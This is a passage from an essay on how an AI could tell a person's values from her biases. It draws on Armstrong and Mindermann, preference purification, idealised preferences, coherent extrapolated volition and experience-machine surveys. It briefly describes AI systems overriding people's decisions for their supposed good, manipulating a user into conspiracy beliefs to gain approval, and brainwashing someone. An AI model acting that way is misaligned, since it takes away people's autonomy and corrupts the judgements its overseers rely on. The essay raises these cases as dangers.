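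An experimenter could test for the status quo bias by telling Mara she has been in the tank all along and asking whether she wants to leave. The biased hedonist would now add 5 to the tank's score and stay, by 15 to 6, while someone who valued reality would leave. But a hedonist might instead have a prejudice against artificial experiences that takes 5 off the tank's score whether she is inside or outside it. She would refuse to enter and choose to leave, just like someone who values reality. Experiments can therefore rule out particular biases, but for every value, some possible bias would produce the same behaviour in every situation.

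### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. The silly pairs need hardly any longer a program than the policy does, because a program that writes out *π* needs only a short extra instruction, such as "value whatever *π* does", to produce one.

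A sensible account of Mara would probably be longer, because it has to include how strong each of her biases is and how that strength varies. In one experiment that the paper cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose a silly pair adds 100 bits to the policy and the sensible pair adds 10,000. A standard simplicity rule halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so the AI would favour the silly pair by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰⁰.

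Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but call it a conjecture. A critic could reply that brains contain something like goals and a planner, so the shortest program for Mara's behaviour might have to include them. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other.

A different reward and planner would still fit Mara's behaviour equally well. If we reverse her reward and make her planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. Reversing both takes only a few instructions, so the AI can't use simplicity to tell whether Mara wants what she seems to want or the exact opposite. Physicists could reverse parts of their own theories in the same way without worrying, because both versions would make the same predictions. But an AI that helps Mara acts on the reward without the planner, so the two rewards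 would lead it to take opposite actions.

Examining a person's reasoning might reveal more about her values than watching her behavior. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. An observer who could read her reasoning like a program would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the parts of her brain that represent the cards and Bob aren't labeled, so the observer would first have to work out which are which.

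### Assumptions that would settle the case

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave humans much the same "empathy modules", so two people who watch a third tend to reach similar conclusions. On this account, they agree because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot be learned from observation alone.

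Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* discusses one such assumption, that people's stated regrets are accurate. If Mara said every January that she wished she had sold the shop, an AI with this assumption would count keeping it as an error. If the AI also assumed that sincere statements are accurate, and Mara said she wanted a real life even though she understood how pleasant the tank was, it would treat her refusal of the tank as an expression of her values. A designer who assumed that only feelings can matter to anyone would have the AI treat her refusal as a bias. The old dispute between hedonists and Nozick would then become a dispute about which assumption to build into the AI.

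Designers could also take their assumptions from psychology, or from judgements that most people share. But those judgements may differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A person's account of her own values can also change with the order of the questions.

Recent research on inferring values mostly makes progress by assuming that either the reward or the planner is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers can sometimes treat the reward as known. If a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, her choices can reveal mistaken beliefs about her chances. Nobody knows Mara's reward in this way. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes more optimistically that "the values behind a choice can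 be recovered from the choice itself", but it uses a model of how values lead to choices, so the researchers have supplied the planner.

Other researchers adjust how much weight an AI gives each human choice. Many AI systems learn from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In a common model, each judge has a rationality level, *β*, and the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to e^(*βR*), where *R* is how good the answer is. If one answer is better by 1, a judge with *β* = 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time and a judge with *β* = 0.2 only 55 per cent, so the second judge's choice is weaker evidence. Some methods lower *β* for every judgement made in a situation that tends to bias people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that this also gives less weight to judgements that avoided the bias, and adjusts *β* to the particular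 responses instead, though someone still has to decide which responses count as biased.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem. In an experiment on risky choices, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that learned from people's past choices with agents that followed their written instructions. About half the participants got their preferences across better through choices and a quarter through instructions, with no difference for the rest. People who showed more biases were harder to predict either way, but especially from their instructions.

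Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a narrower version of the planner result in *From Observation to Intervention*. Suppose an option succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but the person trying it mistakes half of its failures for successes. She will think it succeeds 70 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). She will then act exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and an AI that sees only her actions can only guess which she is.

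The AI can sometimes tell bias from values by intervening. With confirmation bias, people discount bad news more heavily the surer they already are. If the AI makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it and a strongly biased person keeps choosing it. In Mara's case, the AI would have to sabotage the shop for a while to see whether she recognized that it was failing. Even then, the test works only if she is running the shop to make sales. If she kept it open through a terrible year, she might be ignoring the evidence, or she might be running it for reasons other than money.

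An AI that got the assumptions right could still be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person pursues her reward imperfectly, an AI that knows the reward can get her more of it by overriding her decisions. They call this the darker side of the argument that a helpful robot shouldn't blindly obey irrational people, and acknowledge that their model doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination.

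### The search for true preferences in economics

Economists met the same problem earlier. They traditionally assumed that people choose what they prefer, so that choices reveal preferences. Psychologists then showed that choices also depend on details that seem irrelevant. Many behavioural economists responded by treating the inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach models each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no reason to think such an agent exists.

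One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others were first given the mug and then asked what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. The usual explanation is loss aversion, which makes losing something feel worse than gaining it feels good. It seems irrational to value a mug at more than twice as much because you've just been given it, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

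Infante and colleagues then ask what would happen if someone removed a person's errors. In their example, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. If these facts don't settle which is better, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does. If he forced himself to form a fixed preference, he would be inventing one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly criticises AI researchers for often assuming that people roughly maximise some fixed reward, when people may have values they can't compare and may construct their preferences as they go.

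The statistician Leonard Savage once caught himself in an inconsistency of this kind. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. If *u* is the value he places on a prize, and nothing is worth 0, then his first choice implies

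0.11 × *u*($500,000) > 0.10 × *u*($2.5 million)

and his second implies the reverse. Savage redescribed the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets, changed his second choice, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he reached a view he could live with, but see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without relying on the odd psychology of an inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. But a student could make the two mug prices fit by changing either one, so an AI couldn't tell from coherence alone which price to keep.

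Infante and colleagues accept some corrections. They agree that energy customers make a mistake when they face complicated tariffs for an identical product and pick a more expensive one. They also allow an adviser to resolve inconsistent answers for a practical purpose, as a doctor might when deciding for an unconscious patient, provided nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. An AI could likewise settle on a price for Mara's old mugs without telling her that it was her true valuation.

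### Errors by a person's own lights

The energy customer's choice is a mistake because she was trying to pay less. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea by separating three ways a decision could go wrong. People can misunderstand their options or the consequences, fail to pick the option that best meets their own aims, or have the wrong aims. Evidence can reveal a misunderstanding, and sometimes a failure to pick the best option, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that it could ever prove someone's aims wrong. If a man knows all the health risks of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, more facts won't show that his judgement is mistaken.

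In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to obey, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. About 85 per cent wanted such rules to determine their choices, compared with about 10 per cent for deliberately perverse versions. The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had endorsed. When the experimenters pointed out a conflict, participants changed their lottery choices in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

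So people do recognise some of their inconsistencies as errors, but the result is weaker than it first appears. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that participants treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. Independence, the rule that Savage broke, was not one of them. Participants may have rejected it, but Bayle and colleagues suspect that they didn't understand how they had broken it.

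An AI also can't identify irrational choices just by asking people how sure they are. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues found that people often had low confidence because they were nearly indifferent between the options or feared an unlucky result, not because they thought they had chosen badly. Checking whether people understood their options was more reliable but missed many errors. A third method looked for the same pattern of choices in tasks with an objectively right answer. It implied that avoiding small risks was a mistake, whereas the confidence method implied that taking them was.

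### From arithmetic to promises

Arithmetic errors are the easiest to tell apart from values. If Mara adds up the month's takings as £4,300 when they come to £3,400, she will thank anyone who points it out, because she was trying to find the total. The same goes for false beliefs, such as thinking the shop loses £200 a month when it loses £900. The AI can show her the accounts, and if she still wants to keep the shop, her wish didn't depend on that mistake.

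People with addictions differ in whether they want to stop. A smoker who has tried to quit five times, and hides her cigarettes from herself, is treating her craving as an obstacle. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with a "hot" impulsive system and a "cold" planning one may suit someone like her. An AI that weakened the craving at her request would be helping her do what she has been trying to do. But another smoker may know the risks, enjoy smoking and have no wish to stop. She is in the same position as the man with the sugary drinks, and the AI could call her habit an error only if she were wrong about something.

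Loss aversion is harder to classify. A student who learns about the mug experiment might decide that owning a mug for five minutes is no reason to ask more for it than she would pay, and settle on one price. The AI can show her that her two prices conflict, but resolving the conflict is up to her. Mara is attached to her shop, and might likewise refuse £100,000 for it even though she would never have bought it for £50,000. But she can say why owning it matters to her, while the student probably has nothing similar to say about the mug.

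Loyalty to one's family can look like a bias to anyone who thinks everyone's interests should count equally. Suppose Mara plans to spend £1,000 on her nephew's rent, though she knows the money would do more good for strangers. If she wrongly believes he will pay her back, the AI can correct that. Once she knows he won't, she has no false belief left to correct. A moral philosopher might still persuade her to give the money to strangers, but they would be arguing about values.

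Promises to the dead may look even more irrational to an AI that considers only consequences. Suppose Mara promised her sister, who has since died, that she would go on tending their mother's roses. It takes up her Sundays, and her sister will never know. If the dead can't be upset, Mara would be mistaken to keep the promise only because she thought breaking it would upset her sister. But she may know her sister can't be upset and still think the promise binds her. Even if Bramble is right that nothing can benefit the dead, it doesn't follow that she owes them nothing.

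The bookshop could involve both an error and a value. The AI could ask Mara whether she would take the shop on today if she had never put any money into it. If she says no, and explains that she only keeps it so the money won't have been wasted, the AI can point out that selling wouldn't waste any more of it. She may well agree and sell. If she says yes, because it was her grandfather's, the sunk-cost error doesn't explain why she keeps it, and the AI has no grounds for correcting her attachment.

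## Idealised preferences and reflective equilibrium

When Mara's AI asks whether she would take the shop on today, it tests for a single error. Several philosophers have proposed correcting every error at once. They hold that what is good for Mara is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Philosophers also use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they agree. Both ideas seem to suit an AI meant to help people without destroying what they value, because the AI could correct a person's mistakes and still let her say what matters.

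### The fully informed adviser

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, considered defining a person's good as what that person would want now if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Vividness matters as well as accuracy. Mara may know that a buyer would gut the shop, but she might feel differently about selling once she pictures her grandfather's shelves in a skip.

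Richard Brandt turned this into a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without anyone praising or scolding her. Her rational desires are the ones that survive. Someone who has hated dogs since one bit her as a child might stop hating them after reminding herself often enough that most dogs don't bite.

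In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a man's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a sick traveller called Lonnie craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Because Railton's test is what the informed person would want for her uninformed self, it can count a guidebook as good for someone who would not want one if she knew everything.

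The two theories could give different answers about the shop. If Mara's attachment faded during the exercise, it would fail Brandt's test. Railton's adviser might also have lost the attachment, but still want the real Mara to keep it because she would be lonely without it.

### A principle and two judgements

John Rawls made reflective equilibrium famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident about and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) notes that people using this method usually give their intuitions substantial but limited weight, and that a principle can also gain support from its simplicity or its own appeal.

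Suppose Mara starts with the principle that it is good to remove any painful feeling that no longer does anything useful. She also judges that it would be good to end her back pain and bad to end her grief. The principle fits her judgement about the back pain. But her grief can't bring her sister back, and if she has already learned what she can from it, the principle implies that she should let the AI remove it.

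She could revise the principle to say that it is good to remove a useless painful feeling unless the feeling fits what it is about. It would still be good to remove back pain, which isn't about anything, but her grief for her sister can stay because it fits her loss. It would also be good to remove her panic when the phone rings late at night, a case she hadn't considered when she revised the principle. If she agrees about the panic, she has some reason to think she didn't add the exception just to protect her grief.

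However, she could keep the original principle and decide that she was wrong about grief, and her views would be just as consistent. Norman Daniels argued in 1979 for a wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles and background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how emotions work. Moller's claim that we perceive value partly through our emotions would support revising the principle. Evidence that grief is a by-product of whatever keeps infants close to their parents might support giving up her judgement about grief. Mara would then have more reasons to consider, but she would still have to decide how much a theory about infants should count against a firm conviction about her sister.

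### What correction could protect

Neither approach assumes that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting. A fully informed Mara could know exactly how hedonium would feel and still not want to become it. She could also know how well she would sleep without her grief and still want to keep the grief. An AI that acted on her informed preferences would have to respect both choices, whereas an AI that maximised pleasure would override them.

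Informed approval is also harder to manufacture than actual approval. The system in Carroll and colleagues' example gains by converting Bob to conspiracy theories, because it counts his later enthusiasm for them. If it instead used the ratings Bob would give if he were well informed and knew the theories were false, every exposure would score as badly as the first, and converting him would gain it nothing. This holds only if the system derived those ratings from Bob as he was before the first exposure.

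In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith collects cases in which idealisation seems to give the right answer. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Carlsmith points out that Alfred is mistaken about how to get what he wants, while Harriet has two conflicting desires, and full information won't settle which should take priority.

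Theories of idealised preference get much of their plausibility from cases like Alfred's and most of their difficulties from cases like Harriet's. Mara's attachment to the shop could be either kind of case.

### Whether one viewpoint can hold every life

An adviser who compares the lives Mara could lead has to know what each would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel doubts that one person could know this about all of them. Some lives depend on ignorance. For example, an Amish woman who has never learned what other lives are open to her has experiences that a worldly adviser can't share. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would change how the adviser experienced the later ones. If someone erased the adviser's memories between lives and restored them all at the end, the adviser might be in no state to judge anything.

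Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that different lives also require different characters. One life may suit only an ambitious person and another only a placid one, and nobody can fully appreciate both from the inside without changing personality. An impartial spectator who tries to compare how well different people's lives go faces the same problem. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* describes attributes that the spectator "cannot acquire without changing who she is".

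The objection matters most for the changes an AI might offer. An adviser who had lived with Pearce's recalibrated feelings might find ordinary grief unbearable and tell Mara to accept the treatment at once. An adviser without that experience would be telling her to refuse the treatment without knowing what its effects feel like.

Defenders can reply that good advice doesn't require full information. Mara is choosing between a few likely futures, and she can learn much about them from people who have sold a family business. This is a good reply if idealised preferences are only a guide to what is good for her. But on Railton's theory, the fully informed preference is what makes something good for her. If no single viewpoint can contain full information, defenders of the theory have to rely on partial information and explain what follows when two partly informed advisers disagree.

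### Whether the adviser is still Mara

Rosati also questions why anyone should obey such an adviser. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper reports that she thinks a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, desire theorists start from a similar intuition that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. An adviser with vastly more knowledge and experience might have goals that are completely alien to those of the person being advised.

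Carlsmith's 2021 essay describes "Galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He warns that it would be a terrible mistake for Carlsmith to create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become as alien as a paperclip maximiser. On a theory that defines Carlsmith's good by what an ideal version of him would want, it is hard to see what fact could settle which of these has happened.

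Sobel adds that an adviser who had known much richer lives might see her former self as we would see someone with severe brain damage, and might even think her better off dead. Railton's adviser chooses for the real person, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the adviser might sincerely want death for that person.

A designer could stop the correction where Mara would no longer understand the adviser's reasons. That would rule out Galaxy Joe, but also any truth she couldn't yet follow. A person's moral views can improve a great deal over a lifetime, for reasons that person might not have understood at the start.

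### The order of reflection

Two equally well-informed versions of Mara might disagree because they considered the same arguments in a different order. Suppose she finds each of these claims plausible:

1. Her promise to her dead sister to tend the roses still binds her.
2. A promise binds someone only if breaking it would wrong somebody.
3. Nobody can wrong the dead.

If breaking the promise could wrong only her sister, the claims can't all be true. Suppose Mara keeps the claims she has already accepted and rejects any new one that conflicts with them. If she accepts the second and third claims first, she will conclude that the promise no longer binds her. If she starts with the first two, she will conclude that people can wrong the dead, and she will go on tending the roses. In both cases, she has heard every argument and ends up with consistent views.

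She could avoid this by considering all three claims before rejecting any. But then the result would depend on how she weighed them, and someone would have to choose a method for weighing them. With most questions, we could choose the method most likely to find the right answer, just as we would ask someone with an accurate watch for the time. Carlsmith points out that idealising theories can't justify a method this way, because on these theories the method's result is what makes the answer right.

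Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a method. It might be possible to identify the best one without consulting Mara, but this seems to require assumptions about what matters. Mara could choose it herself, though she might be undecided or choose badly. Or an idealised Mara could choose it, but that is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Many bad methods would also produce people who approve of them. For example, someone brainwashed by an AI into loving paperclips might well call the process enlightenment.

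It is also unclear when to stop idealising. If ten copies of Mara thinking for a thousand years would be a good test of her values, a hundred copies thinking for a million years would seem better.

Defenders of idealisation can hope that different methods will give the same answer if people reflect for long enough. They can also tolerate some disagreement. Carlsmith thinks it would clearly be a mistake for him to devote his life to eating bricks, because hardly any idealised version of him would want to. Nearly every idealised version of Mara would want the back pain gone, but they might disagree about the shop and the roses. Idealisation would then give her clear answers mainly to the questions she least needs help with.

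### When the correction is one of the removals

Philosophers often want the idealised person to be calm as well as informed. Carlsmith asks why we should trust our calm judgments more than our emotional ones. A designer who wants a calm adviser would remove her grief before asking her whether grief is worth keeping. But if Moller is right that Mara takes in her loss partly by grieving, this adviser can't fully appreciate what the death meant.

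Requiring consistency can do the same to loyalty. Suppose Mara wants to be fair to everyone and also wants to help her nephew before she helps strangers. If her corrected self must be fully consistent, she can't keep both desires as they are, and a designer who considers partiality a bias would probably drop the second. Carlsmith asks why consistency should be able to eliminate a value instead of being one value among others. Similarly, most people are glad that Harriet's wish to be kinder overrides her sadism, but a man raised to be ashamed of his love for another man may also wish that he didn't feel it. If the correction always put wishes about desires ahead of the desires themselves, it would remove his love.

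Defenders have a good answer to part of this. The correction happens only in imagination, so Mara keeps her grief and loyalty unless the adviser tells her to give them up. Railton's theory also allows the adviser to have emotions. An AI could consult a calm version of Mara and a grieving one, and leave her feelings alone unless both advised a change. That would protect her grief fairly well, but a designer would have to add this cautious rule, because it doesn't follow from the idea of full information.

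### Reflecting one's way to hedonism

Sidgwick considered the informed-desire definition of a person's good and, after careful thought, concluded that only pleasant consciousness is ultimately good. A corrected Mara might reach the same conclusion, and she would then want the AI to do what a hedonist would have recommended from the start.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, people who spend time in blissful experience machines regularly come to believe that nothing is better, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. Good food and romantic love also work partly through such signals. Someone who now cares more about other things learns that she too would change her mind. If full information includes knowing what the machine is like, her idealised adviser has to try it and will come to share the users' view. If the designer excludes that experience, a hedonist can object that the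 adviser has never tried what she rejects.

A defender can accept the result and say that an AI destroys nothing worth keeping if it gives Mara what she would want after faultless reflection. People do sometimes give up a value for good reasons. But Mara hasn't done that reflection, and she still wants her shop. If the AI removed her attachment to it because an imaginary Mara had become a hedonist, the real Mara would lose something she valued without having heard any of the arguments.

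Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers whom we may ignore. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self's values. This seems right about the friend, and it also lets Mara reject hedonist advisers. But idealised preferences then no longer determine what is good for anyone, because the real person has to decide which adviser to trust.

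### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the idealised wishes of humanity as a whole. He was partly responding to the danger of an overprotective AI, like the robots in the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, which prevent humans from feeling pain or distress but disregard their liberty. Yudkowsky thought that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so programmers who gave an AI ten moral principles would lose whatever they left off the list. He wanted the AI to consult people's minds instead.

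In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his "volition" is for B. To find humanity's volition, the AI would work out what people would want under several conditions:

- They know more and think faster.
- They are more like the people they wish they were.
- They have "grown up farther together", since people change partly by living with and talking to others.
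- Their wishes converge and support one another instead of conflicting.
- The AI extrapolates and interprets their wishes as they would want it to.

The second condition can involve removing an emotion. Fred plans to murder Steve and believes he is protecting other people. The AI looks into his mind and finds that he actually hates Steve, though he also believes hatred never justifies killing. When it models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count the murder as part of his volition. This is reasonable because Fred hopes to outgrow hatred. Modelling Mara with less grief would distort her wishes unless she hoped to outgrow grief.

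Yudkowsky also suggested measuring how reliable each extrapolation is. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. The greater these are, the less the AI should act on the wish, though a distant wish could still count as a warning. If our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might also outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

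Under these rules, a determined minority could probably stop an AI from abolishing grief for everyone. But before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided the rules might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. He kept them only as arrangements people might choose later, so they are not firm protections.

The proposal's critics, including Yudkowsky himself, have mostly worried about whether anyone could build such an AI and whether people's wishes would agree. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists these as the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky answers the worry about agreement by arguing that much disagreement comes from factual errors that the AI would correct, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. If people still wanted nothing in common, the AI should stop rather than invent an answer.

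Agreement could be worse than disagreement if most people were selfish. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20 per cent of people care about fairness, and the rest vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. He admits his proposal doesn't rule this out. He refuses to add a bill of rights because he thinks the programmers would impose their own values on everyone else and get at least three rights out of ten wrong. Instead, he considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off.

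An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be horrified by some of the things we are proudest of, such as interracial marriage. A judge who vetoed anything shocking would therefore block moral progress, but a more permissive judge might approve the torture.

Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that he might abandon the idea within a year. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restated it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI, suitable only if the developers are extremely confident that they can align the AI with a complicated target.

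### Whether people would agree after reflection

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this hope in two essays published by Forethought in 2025. In *No Easy Eutopia*, they ask how close people would have to get to the right values. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach. By that standard, even a peaceful solar system of a hundred billion happy, free people might fall far short. If value is proportional to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value of that best future, because Forethought counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach.

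Theories that put an upper limit on value are easier to satisfy, but many are demanding in another way. If a theory adds up good and bad things separately and caps each total, a very large civilisation could reach the limit for good things and still lose most of its value through a tiny proportion of bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that, on most plausible theories, a mostly great future is a narrow target.

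Their model of value as a product of factors supports the same conclusion. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future achieves about 3 per cent of the maximum. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that such a model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. A low percentage can also sound bleaker than it should. Moorhouse pointed out in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but would still be far from barren.

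*Convergence and Compromise* discusses whether people would pursue the same narrow goal after reflecting. Today, hedonists and desire theorists both want to cure diseases, since health helps people to feel good and to get what they want. With far more powerful technology, hedonists might design lives of uniform bliss, while desire theorists might design lives in which people achieve their ambitions. Forethought suggests that people agree now partly because they have done so little moral reflection, and that their views could move further apart as they reflect more.

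Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The US government pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

If there are no objective moral truths, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason why people's reflections should end in the same place. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on exactly which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. Even if there are objective truths, people might discover them and not care. For example, someone may suspect that after centuries of thought she would spend the money for her partner's birthday present on strangers, and still buy the present.

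This challenges the basis of coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky relied on what humans have in common, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human nature is too weak to lead people to such a precise target. They find it more plausible either that almost nobody would converge or that the pull of the right values would be strong enough for many AIs and aliens to converge too. Yudkowsky could answer that his proposal requires much less agreement, because he thought the AI might give humanity only emergency help and leave it to make its other decisions.

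MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining. People who care about ordinary human happiness might be satisfied with one galaxy and let utilitarians have the rest, much as in Bostrom's compromise. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom could agree to create people who are both blissful and wise. But threats could spoil these bargains, since a group that doesn't mind animal suffering could threaten to cause it unless another group gave up resources. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, but he now estimates it at 5 to 10 per cent.

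### AIs that reason as people would

Even without a plan for the whole of humanity, AIs will have to reason about values in situations nobody has faced. Carlsmith's 2026 essay compares philosophy to the machine learning problem of handling cases unlike the ones a system was trained on. People learned to use words like "loyalty" and "grief" in a world where nobody could edit an attachment or make sadness feel pleasant. If Mara asks whether recalibrated grief would still be grief, her AI has to extend the concept to a new case, and there may be more than one consistent way to do it.

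Carlsmith wants AIs to do this in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. They need to be both capable of such reasoning and disposed to use it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable eventually, so the greater worry is that an AI could reason as people would but wouldn't. Forethought's essay *Can AI do philosophy?* is also optimistic about AIs' ability, partly because philosophy needs no physical experiments and could therefore go quickly.

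Bad philosophy is hard to detect, however. A bridge may fall if an AI designs it badly, but no instrument will show that the AI was wrong to tell Mara her loyalty is a confusion. She could ask how people would judge its argument after reflecting, but the answer might depend on which people reflected and in what order.

Carlsmith doesn't think AIs need exactly the right values, because people don't have to build an AI that they would need to trust as dictator of the universe. An AI that only advised Mara could give her the arguments for keeping and selling the shop, tell her where informed versions of her would probably disagree, and leave the decision to her. She might still choose badly, but she could reconsider with the same attachments and feelings she had before.

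## Surveys and experiments on what people would choose

An AI that leaves such decisions to people like Mara will get whatever answers they give, so it helps to know what those answers tend to be. Nozick guessed that nearly everyone would refuse his experience machine, and for decades philosophers relied on the guess without checking it. In 2012 the philosopher Dan Weijers gave the original scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of them (84 per cent) refused, as Weijers (2013) reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*

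The guess was right, but the students' reasons were not always the ones philosophers had assumed. About a third of those who turned down Nozick's machine ignored one of his stipulations, for example by saying they had responsibilities to other people. Nine per cent gave reasons like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which a hedonist could also give.

### Telling people they are already in the machine

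Some refusals may come from status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a study of two groups of electricity customers, one with a reliable but expensive service and the other with a cheaper, less reliable one. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of each group preferred what they already had, and only 6 per cent preferred what the other group had.

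Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested for the bias by reversing Nozick's choice. He asked undergraduates to imagine being told that their brains had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and that a computer program had produced everything they remembered. They could return to their real lives or stay connected and have their memory of the conversation erased. Each group of about 24 students heard something different about the life outside. The table shows the percentages reported by The Chronicle of Higher Education and by Weijers, alongside what three imaginary people who each care about only one thing would choose.

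| Life outside the machine | Chose to leave | Wants only pleasure | Wants only reality | Wants only to keep her present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | Stays | Leaves | Stays |
| Not described | 54% | Could do either | Leaves | Stays |
| "Not at all like" life so far | 41% | Could do either | Leaves | Stays |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |

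The prison result is the most dramatic, but a hedonist can explain it as easily as De Brigard can. The Monaco result is harder to explain, because life there offers more reality and, presumably, more pleasure, yet half the students still chose to stay where they were. In groups this small, though, the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. De Brigard (2025) still defends his explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds risk aversion to it, since an unfamiliar life is risky even if it is luxurious.

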